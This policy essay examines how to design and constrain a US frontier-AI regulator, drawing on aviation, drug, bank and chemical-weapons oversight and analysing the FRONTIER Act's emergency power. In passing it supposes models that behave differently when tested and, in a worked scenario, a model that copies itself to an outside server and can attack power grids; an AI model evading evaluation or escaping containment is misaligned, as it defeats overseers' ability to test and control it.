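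Congress responded by keeping delegation but tightening the FAA's control over delegated staff. An AI regulator would face the same choice. The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors would at least work for outside organisations rather than for the developer. Officials would still need enough expertise to notice when a routine check had become important, and a regulator with three or four real experts could easily miss the change.

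Amodei's comparison between models and aircraft is weakest on the evidence from accidents. Airlines make millions of flights a year, and after a crash investigators can usually recover the wreckage and the flight recorder. An AI regulator would be trying to prevent disasters that have never happened, so it could learn little from a long period without one. Some users also deliberately look for ways to make AI models fail, a problem aircraft designers don't have with their customers.

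### Medicines and two kinds of mistake

A regulator that approves products can let through a harmful one or hold back a useful one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has done both, but the public notices harmful approvals more. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. An FDA scientist, David Graham, estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. People who die because a good drug arrives late are much harder to identify, and few of their families know whom to blame. An agency that tries to avoid only visible mistakes will therefore tend to approve products too slowly.

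More staff can reduce a regulator's delays without a large loss of safety. In 1992, Congress tried to speed up the FDA by letting it charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. The GAO found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.1% of those approved in 1985–1992 to 3.5% of those approved in 1993–2000.

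Deadlines also had a drawback. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline were several times as likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and few drugs are withdrawn, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the finding supports Khan's concern, because a tired reviewer who approves a product on the last day causes much the same problem as a law that approves it automatically once the deadline passes.

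The FDA can also rely on trials in which the patients resemble the people who will take the drug. Testers can't sample an AI model's future users this way, because the most dangerous users will try things that ordinary users don't. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. A bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, whereas a model that helps someone hack a hospital harms people who never chose to use it. That justifies more caution than looking only at the benefits to users would suggest.

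### Examiners inside banks

Bank supervisors avoid some of the problems of one-off approval by watching banks continuously. Examiners who work inside the largest banks can read internal documents and question managers throughout the year. Embedded evaluators at AI companies would do something similar and could notice a problem during training, long before a release test.

Finding a problem helps only if someone acts on it. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved safety warnings from its supervisors when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but were slow to force it to fix them. Customers then withdrew $42 billion in a single day. AI developers can also move quickly, so an embedded evaluator needs to be able to quickly reach an official who can issue an order.

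Long contact can also make examiners too sympathetic to the companies they examine. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor and former banker, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. He found that they deferred too much to the banks. One employee told him they had seen this happening within three weeks on site. Regulators can rotate examiners between companies, but with only five frontier developers, each examiner would soon have worked at all of them.

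Bank examiners also have advantages that AI evaluators lack. They can follow accounting rules to measure a loan or a bank's reserves, whereas experts still disagree about how to measure a model's tendency to evade control. A bank also can't easily ignore a supervisor, because it needs a charter and deposit insurance to operate, while a frontier developer needs neither.

### How an industry captures its regulator

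Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is often the purpose of regulation from the start, because established companies want rules that keep competitors out. Capture can also happen without bad intentions, when officials hear mostly from the industry and gradually adopt its assumptions.

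For AI, the most likely route is through measurement. OpenAI wants CAISSI to work with developers on measures of recursive self-improvement, using figures the developers supply. Khan points out that whoever defines the benchmark largely decides what counts as dangerous, even if the law is neutral. This work has to rely on industry knowledge, so Khan recommends publishing the methods, having independent experts check them and leaving the final version to the public body. The last step matters most and is the one that requires officials who can win a technical argument.

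Many of those officials will have worked at the companies, since few other people have the necessary experience. Some will want to go back and might treat a future employer gently. The evidence from other fields is mixed. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined law firms defending companies had generally been tougher in their government cases, perhaps because this showed off their skill. The exception was lawyers who moved to defence firms in Washington. A ban on ever returning to industry would therefore be too strict, and would make hiring almost impossible. A waiting period of a year or two and a rule against judging a former employer's models would deal with the clearest conflicts.

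### What compliance would cost developers

Published estimates of compliance costs vary widely, even when they use the same data. In 2021 Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated for the European Commission that a company selling a high-risk AI product would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up a quality management system, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, used the study's figures to predict that the AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Some of the study's researchers replied that this prediction treated a worst case as typical, because many companies already did much of what the law required.

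Those estimates concern products such as hiring software. A frontier developer would pay more, but it also has far more money. If it employed 50 people on compliance at $1 million each per year and paid $50 million a year for outside verification, the total would be $100 million a year, or 0.2% of annual revenue of $50 billion.

Delay could easily cost more. If a new model would raise the same company's revenue by 10%, each week of waiting costs it about as much as a whole year of compliance:

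$50 billion × 10% ÷ 52 ≈ $96 million a week

The calculation is crude, because some customers would only delay buying. But it shows why developers should care more about how quickly an agency works than about how many forms it sends them. IFP's fully funded CAISSI would cost $84 million a year, less than a week of delay would cost one such company. Cutting an agency's budget can therefore make its rules more expensive to obey, so a business that wants light regulation has a good reason to support a well-staffed regulator.

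A team of five and a modest audit might cost a small developer $6 million a year, a serious burden for a company with $20 million in revenue. Khan notes that OpenAI's plan includes a promise to protect start-ups but does not specify the threshold or who would pay.

### Who should pay for the agency

An agency's source of money affects whom it fears to offend.

| Source of money | Example | Main danger |
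|---|---|---|
| Yearly vote in Congress | CAISSI | Politicians can starve the agency or reward it for convenient findings |
| Fee for each review | NRC and FDA | Companies gain influence over targets, or pay for the agency's slowness |
| Levy on every supervised company | Federal supervision of national banks | A few large payers become too important |
| Donations through a foundation | The NIST Foundation that a bill in Congress would create | Donors decide which work gets done |

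IFP supports using the foundation to pay for fellowships and partnerships, while leaving Congress to fund CAISSI's core work. That limit is important because people would have little reason to trust the results if a developer's donation paid for the people testing its models.

A levy on AI companies looks fairer, because taxpayers wouldn't have to pay to supervise some of the world's richest businesses. But it could make the regulator depend on the companies it supervises, as happened with the Office of Thrift Supervision, a former federal bank regulator. The office relied on fees from the institutions it supervised, which could switch to another regulator if they were unhappy. Washington Mutual alone supplied 12% to 15% of its revenue. The office treated the bank leniently for years, and in 2008 Washington Mutual became the largest bank failure in American history. Congress abolished the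 office two years later.

An AI regulator would depend on even fewer companies for its budget. If five developers shared the cost equally, each would supply 20%. If Congress created only one regulator, developers couldn't switch to another, but they could lobby for a lower fee or threaten to move some work abroad.

Congress could reduce this danger by fixing the levy in law as a share of AI spending and sending the money to the Treasury. Khan estimates that an earlier House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISSI. If five developers each spend $20 billion a year on AI, a levy of 0.1% would raise that amount. Congress could then fund the agency for several years at a time, so that neither a developer nor a president could easily cut its budget after an unwelcome test result.

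## Legal limits on a regulator's powers

A regulator with enough money and skilled staff can also do more damage if its leaders misuse it. Legislators can limit when it may stop a model, what information it may collect and share, and who may dismiss its head. The most detailed American attempt to limit orders to stop a model is section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model in an emergency.

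### The emergency power, clause by clause

The July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Secretary act only after finding that a company's development, release or internal use of a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's threshold is 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, so a thousand separate thefts of $5 million each would not count unless a court treated them as one incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

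The word "imminent" restricts the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material. Read literally, this definition covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster could be years away. Many models with strong hacking ability might qualify. Congress could fix this by requiring a serious chance of harm within a stated period, such as 90 days.

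The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, the finding must also include a technical assessment that applies them. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods, so the Secretary can avoid the assessment by publishing none. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, who would run the rest of the system, but the Secretary can ignore the advice.

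An emergency order starts as a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time. A final order needs the full written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

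An order can restrict particular users, uses or ways of accessing the model instead of shutting it down. The necessity step of a proportionality test would require the Secretary to choose the mildest measure that would work, but the bill does not. Its closest requirement applies only after the order has taken effect, when the Secretary must lift any part that is not needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk.

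The difference between a narrow order and a full suspension can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. On the earlier assumption that a new model would raise a large company's $50 billion revenue by 10%, a 45-day suspension would cost it about $620 million:

$50 billion × 10% × 45 ÷ 365 ≈ $620 million

If the feared disaster would do $1 billion of damage, the bill's minimum, the suspension would need at least a 62% chance of preventing it to be worth the cost. For a $300 billion disaster, a 0.2% chance would be enough. The bill treats both as catastrophic risks and doesn't require the Secretary to consider what an order would cost.

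An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly worked with them to break it. It would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. It would not bind an unconnected person who had already downloaded the model's weights, so the Secretary couldn't use section 8 to search for copies on people's computers.

### One order from start to finish

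Suppose an assessor finds that a very large developer's new model, which only its own staff can use, has copied itself to an outside server and can break into the control systems of power companies. The assessor has 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary, who decides there is no time to give notice. The provisional order forbids the company to run the model with an internet connection. The company applies for a hearing four days later, within the 10 days allowed.

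| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress the order and the reasons for giving no notice |
| 4 | The company applies for a hearing |
| 34 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision on the hearing |
| 41 | The Secretary issues a final order on the last day before the provisional one lapses |
| 42 | The company sues in the federal district court in Washington |
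| 52 | Deadline for the court to set a schedule |
| 131 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the Secretary must share all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The government therefore has the burden of proof, but the bill doesn't define "adequate". The Secretary can also choose the hearing officer and makes the final decision, so the official who issued the order also judges whether it was justified.

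If the company fixes the fault on day 10, it can ask the Secretary to withdraw the order, and the Secretary must answer by day 24. Each order must state the conditions for withdrawing it. Anthropic had no such conditions to work from in June, when it had to negotiate its release from an export-control letter.

The weakest part of section 8 is the delay before a court can get involved. No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the section itself or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, a court might never review it. The Secretary wouldn't have to publish the order either, although Congress would receive a copy. A hostile Secretary could therefore spoil a launch with a single 45-day order and then drop the matter, even though the bill forbids a second provisional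 order based on the same facts.

Congress could let a company challenge the regulator's emergency order in court after 14 days, which is normally the longest a federal judge's emergency order can last when the other side has had no notice. The regulator's order would stay in force unless a judge lifted it, so the public would not have to wait for protection.

The court can set aside a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, and judges applying that test often defer to officials on technical questions. A company that defied an order would face a fine of up to $10 million a day, about 7% of daily revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year. Wilful violations could also lead to up to 10 years in prison, which would probably worry its executives more than the fine.

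Section 8 would also be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier developer's model because of imminent catastrophic risk. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay from the Canary Institute, interprets this as an attempt by Congress to take back some control from the executive. The rule would improve on the situation in 2026, because a company could sue over an informal restriction. But it depends on the government's reason for acting. An official who cited foreign military access, as the June letter did, could argue that section 8 didn't apply, and the company would have to prove that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the official's reason.

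The rule would also conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Section 8 excludes other emergency powers over frontier models unless the law creating them expressly mentions it. Congress would have to choose one department or explain how the two should work together.

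### What the November proposals would change

Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the post requires no Senate confirmation and has no fixed term or budget. Representative Trahan's November revision would require the Senate to confirm the head of the new office. Senators could then reject unqualified nominees and get public promises from other nominees, but they couldn't stop the president from dismissing someone they had confirmed.

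The revised version also adds corrective orders, which would let officials make a company fix a particular problem without suspending its model. These orders suit most of the failures seen so far, such as a test environment with an unprotected internet connection. But because they are milder than a shutdown, officials would probably use them much more often. Companies would therefore need a quick way to appeal them too, or officials could gradually take over decisions about how a company designs its models.

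The SAFE AI Act outline promises due process and a targeted emergency power against "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. "Immediate danger" is probably stricter than the FRONTIER Act's "present or impending" risk. Bureau of AI objects that neither this outline nor California's November recommendations explain what evidence would justify a shutdown. Representative Beyer and his co-sponsors are still asking experts to comment on the text, so they have time to add a definition.

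Unlike section 8, California's plan usefully pairs the power to order a shutdown with containment procedures verified in advance. A stop order does little good if the developer can't find every running copy of the model, and it can do harm if a hospital depends on the model and has no backup.

Most of these limits guard against a Secretary who acts too readily. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* identifies the opposite danger, that nothing in the July bill requires the Secretary to act. And only the assessors of about five very large developers must refer an imminent risk to the Secretary.

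### Inspecting a company without a criminal warrant

Inspectors usually visit a business without any evidence of a crime, so they can't get an ordinary search warrant. The US Supreme Court addressed this problem in 1967 in Camara v. Municipal Court, after a San Francisco tenant refused to let housing inspectors in without a warrant. The court agreed that the inspectors needed one, but it allowed judges to grant it on general grounds, such as the age of the building or the time since the last inspection. A companion case extended the rule to business premises. A judge could therefore authorise an inspection of an AI developer simply because its yearly visit was due.

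In New York v. Burger (1987), the US Supreme Court allowed police to inspect a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant because the state already regulated such businesses closely. A law can permit surprise inspections of a closely regulated industry if the government has a substantial interest, surprise is necessary, and the law limits when, where and what officials may inspect.

The court applied this exception narrowly in Los Angeles v. Patel (2015). The city required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand, and a hotel keeper who refused could go to jail. The court struck down the rule by five votes to four because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they complied. The majority noted that the court had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

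Frontier AI is not on that list, and a court might be reluctant to add an industry with so little history of regulation. It is safer to let a developer challenge a demand before complying, while inspectors make sure that nobody deletes the records. This might delay an inspection by a few days but would rarely prevent one, because a regulator needs much less evidence than a criminal investigator.

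The July bill gives the Under Secretary no power to demand documents directly from a company. Private assessors do most of the inspecting, but the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, may still apply. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that drug tests by private railways counted as government searches because federal rules required or strongly encouraged them. A developer could make the same argument about inspections by an assessor that the government licenses and requires the developer to admit.

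People who use AI models have weaker protection in these cases. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that bank customers had no Fourth Amendment right in their bank's records about them. It made an exception in 2018, requiring police to get a warrant for a week or more of location records from a phone company. Conversations with a chatbot are at least as revealing as location records, but neither ruling settles how courts should treat them. A law that creates an AI regulator should therefore protect users explicitly.

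### Where the information may go

Companies already have fairly strong protection for their secrets. A U.S. federal employee who reveals a trade secret without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. European bank supervisors have a duty of professional secrecy and can generally disclose confidential information only in a summary that doesn't identify any bank. The EU's AI Act also requires officials to protect developers' source code and trade secrets.

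The FRONTIER Act follows this pattern. A developer could remove trade secrets and security details from its published reports, but it would have to explain each redaction and give the Under Secretary the full version. Only officials with a specific need to know could read incident reports. Assessors' reports and supporting materials would be exempt from public-records requests. The bill doesn't give incident reports an express exemption, so officials would have to rely on the general exceptions for trade secrets and similar information to withhold them.

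These clauses mainly protect the companies. The bill lets assessors remove personal information from the public version of a report, but the Under Secretary and the Attorney General can each request the full report and its supporting materials. If an assessor copied users' conversations as evidence, the Attorney General, who oversees the FBI, could obtain them. The bill doesn't stop the FBI from using them in an unrelated investigation.

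A ban on secondary use would close this gap. The law could allow the regulator to use information only to supervise developers, with exceptions for crimes by a developer and for an immediate threat to someone's life. The NSA could still help design hacking tests, but it would receive no user records. To make the ban enforceable, the law could bar prosecutors from using improperly shared records in court and require the regulator to log every transfer for an outside auditor to check.

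American history shows both the value of such bans and their limits. Congress made tax returns confidential in 1976, after President Nixon's aides sought tax information about his opponents. But in April 2025 the Treasury agreed to let immigration officials request taxpayers' addresses under an exception for criminal investigations. The exceptions to a ban therefore matter as much as the ban itself. Congress can also suspend a ban in a crisis, as it did in 1942 when it lifted the confidentiality of census records. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer found that in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area.

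The most reliable limit is to avoid collecting the information. If the developer gives the regulator only totals, a later government would have to demand the underlying conversations before it could misuse them.

### Gun records and chemical plants

Congress used a similar approach for guns. The Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986 forbids the ATF, the federal firearms agency, from making rules that create a national register of guns, owners or sales. Dealers must record each sale, but they keep the records themselves. When police find a gun at a crime scene, the ATF asks the manufacturer which dealer received it, then asks the dealer who bought it. This is slower than searching a database, but the agency still handles hundreds of thousands of traces a year.

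The ban has lasted 40 years, although dealers that close must send the ATF their records, and by November 2021 the agency held about 920 million of them. It stores most of them as digital images and says its staff can't search them by name. In 2016 the GAO reported that the ATF had broken a related spending restriction by combining some closed dealers' electronic records, which it then deleted.

The same design could work for cloud providers' customer records if the law let officials ask about a particular customer for a stated reason but barred agencies from combining the records into a national database. Cloud customers have no equivalent of the powerful gun owners' organisations that watch the ATF closely, so the law would need to require an auditor to check that agencies comply. It should also cover records from providers that close, since records from closed gun dealers became the main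 gap in the firearms law.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, inspectors have to check chemical plants without learning how a company makes its legitimate products. The treaty's most intrusive inspections use a procedure called managed access. The inspected country may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to testing for banned substances. Inspectors can choose rooms at random. If the country refuses access to something, it must make a reasonable effort to show in another way that nothing illegal is there.

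An AI developer could manage access in a similar way, by searching its own records and giving the inspector only totals. To match the treaty's random choice of rooms, the inspector would choose the search terms, the dates and the sample of conversations used to check the results.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. A chemical test can show whether a known substance is present, but no test can show as clearly whether a model is dangerous. Most inspections under the treaty are routine visits to sites countries have declared, and by 2025 no country had requested a surprise "challenge" inspection. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, yet investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. Managed access protects secrets well at sites inspectors know about, but it can't reveal hidden ones.

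### Independence after the Supreme Court's ruling

Until 2026, Congress could try to protect a regulator from political pressure by letting the president dismiss its leaders only for good reason, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that many independent agencies had relied on. An AI regulator that issued orders and collected fines would be using executive power, so the president could almost certainly dismiss its head at will.

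The court left some room for independent bodies. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that some offices created by Congress, such as the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, lack executive power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* that on the same day, the court ruled narrowly that the administration had not given a Federal Reserve governor a chance to argue her case before Trump fired her. But an AI regulator looks much more like the Federal Trade Commission than a central bank.

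A more promising exception allows Congress to set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", as Roberts wrote in a passage quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. The GAO is already such a body. Congress could create a similar one to test models, investigate accidents and publish the results. It couldn't issue stop orders, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. But because its findings would be published, the public could see if a Secretary ignored them.

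It also matters whether a body is established by statute. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* compares the National Transportation Safety Board, which Congress protected with its own statute and budget, with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began in 2022 under an executive order. The latter produced a respected investigation of a Microsoft security failure but had no power to compel evidence. In January 2025 its parent department dissolved it by memo while it was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

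Fixed funding protects a regulator from Congress better than from the president. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's new acting director declined to request the next payment. A law could make payments automatic, but the regulator's head could still refuse to spend the money on inspections.

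Inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside federal departments, have a similar weakness. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors. An inspector general is still worth having, because routine checks of who opened which files can uncover misuse by ordinary staff. But the law should also require the regulator to send those access records to the Government Accountability Office, since the president can't dismiss its head.

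### Expiry dates and whistleblowers

A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless Congress renews it, so those who want to keep the power need the votes. Under current law, Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to end a national emergency if the president vetoes its resolution. The Cato Institute (2022) proposed that emergency declarations should end within about 20 days unless Congress approves them, and that Congress should have to renew them every year. Ellison (2021), in the Duke Law Journal, recommends a similar limit on emergency economic powers, alongside fair procedures for the people affected.

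The FRONTIER Act's 90-day limit is weaker than either proposal because the Secretary can renew an order without anyone else's approval. Congress could allow one renewal and require a judge's approval for any after that. The government would then have up to 225 days, counting the provisional order, to fix the problem or prepare its case. A judge is better suited than Congress to make this decision because it concerns one company and depends on technical evidence.

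A sunset clause for the whole regulator would be riskier. In July 2023 the Department of Homeland Security lost its power to inspect about 3,200 high-risk chemical sites because Congress failed to renew the programme in time, even though it had not decided that the sites were safe. An expiry date therefore suits emergency powers and any collection of personal data, but incident reporting and basic inspections should continue until Congress votes to end them.

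Whistleblowers can reveal abuses that official checks miss. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* says the July bill gives them no way to report a violation. This is mostly right. Employees, like any member of the public, could confidentially report a safety incident. But the reporting system doesn't cover other violations, such as a misleading safety plan, and the bill doesn't stop a company from firing an employee for reporting. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the earlier draft had strong whistleblower protections, which the sponsors left out of the July bill.

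Those protections covered the AI industry. A law meant to prevent surveillance should also protect the regulator's staff and the private assessors, who would be the first to know if officials were collecting users' conversations for another purpose.

### Free speech

American companies could also challenge a regulator under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Courts usually let the government make companies disclose plain facts, such as a list of ingredients. They are more suspicious of a law that makes a company give its opinion on a disputed subject.

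In 2024 a federal appeals court in California blocked two such laws. One required social networks to report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. The other required online businesses to assess how their services might harm children and give the assessment to the state on request. The court considered these assessments compelled speech even though the state would have kept them confidential.

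The FRONTIER Act's reports contain both facts, such as a model's release date and supported languages, and judgements closer to opinion, such as whether the model could cause a catastrophe. However, the government has a stronger interest in preventing mass deaths than in learning how a website defines misinformation. The legally safest rules would require companies to report which tests they ran, what the results were and what they did next.

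If the government lost such a case, the public could be left with less protection than it has now. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* warns that if a court struck down the July bill's disclosure duties, the clause that overrides state laws could survive. States could then no longer enforce similar duties, and no federal ones would replace them. Adding one sentence that makes the override depend on the federal duties would solve this.

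Rules about releasing a model raise a free speech question, because forbidding publication in advance is a prior restraint, which courts rarely allow. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects software source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A research paper describing a training method would almost certainly have strong protection. Model weights are a harder case because they are billions of numbers that nobody reads for their meaning, and a court might treat them mainly as a machine rather than as speech.

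If a court treated a release as speech, section 8 would be vulnerable. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censorship board had to go to court quickly or let the film be shown. A 45-day order that no court can review is hard to reconcile with that ruling. The bill allows constitutional claims against the section and the Secretary's authority, but it is unclear whether this includes a claim that a particular order violates free speech. Earlier court review would make the power easier to defend.

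Free speech law also gives companies some protection from political control. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to sue a former head of New York's Department of Financial Services for allegedly pressuring insurers to drop the group because of its views. The same department now houses the office that will enforce the RAISE Act. Under the 2024 ruling, an AI regulator could not threaten a developer with inspections because its chatbot criticised the governor, but it could take the developer years to prove that this was the reason for the threat.

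### Too weak or too slow

Sceptics of legal limits can point to a power much like section 8. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2025), a 1935 law lets the federal government control the temporary operation of the electricity system during emergencies. In May 2025, just before a Michigan coal plant was due to close, the Energy Secretary used this power to keep it open for 90 days. He renewed the order in August and November. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) concludes that such orders differ significantly from past practice and have a weak legal basis.

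This is strong evidence that a renewable 90-day limit won't stop a determined official, and a good reason to limit renewals and let a judge review an order early. But no procedure can fully control an executive that is willing to break the law and wait for the courts. Limits on what the regulator has are therefore stronger than limits on what it may do. An official can ignore a hearing deadline immediately, but building a database of AI users takes time and the cooperation of many companies, any of which could object.

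The opposite criticism is that hearings, warrants and restrictions on sharing would make the regulator too slow to stop a fast-moving attack. This is partly a misunderstanding of the emergency power, because the Secretary could issue a provisional order without notice that takes effect immediately, before the hearing or any lawsuit. Delay is more likely before the order, while an assessor decides whether to refer the case and the Secretary decides whether the referral is credible. A shorter deadline for referrals and a technical team on call would help more than removing the company's right to a hearing.

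Restrictions on sharing information can cause dangerous delays. In August 2001 an FBI analyst told a criminal investigator that he couldn't join the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who became one of the September 11 hijackers. The 9/11 Commission found that she had misunderstood the rules separating intelligence from criminal investigations. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes a related gap in the FRONTIER Act, which doesn't explain how the Commerce Department should work with the FBI, the federal cyber defence agency and the Pentagon during an attack.

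The regulator would need a short written rule for emergencies that its staff had practised using. The rule could let them immediately share the technical details of an attack, such as the addresses of compromised servers and the model involved, but not users' names or conversations unless someone's life depended on it. Defenders rarely need to see other customers' conversations to shut down one model.
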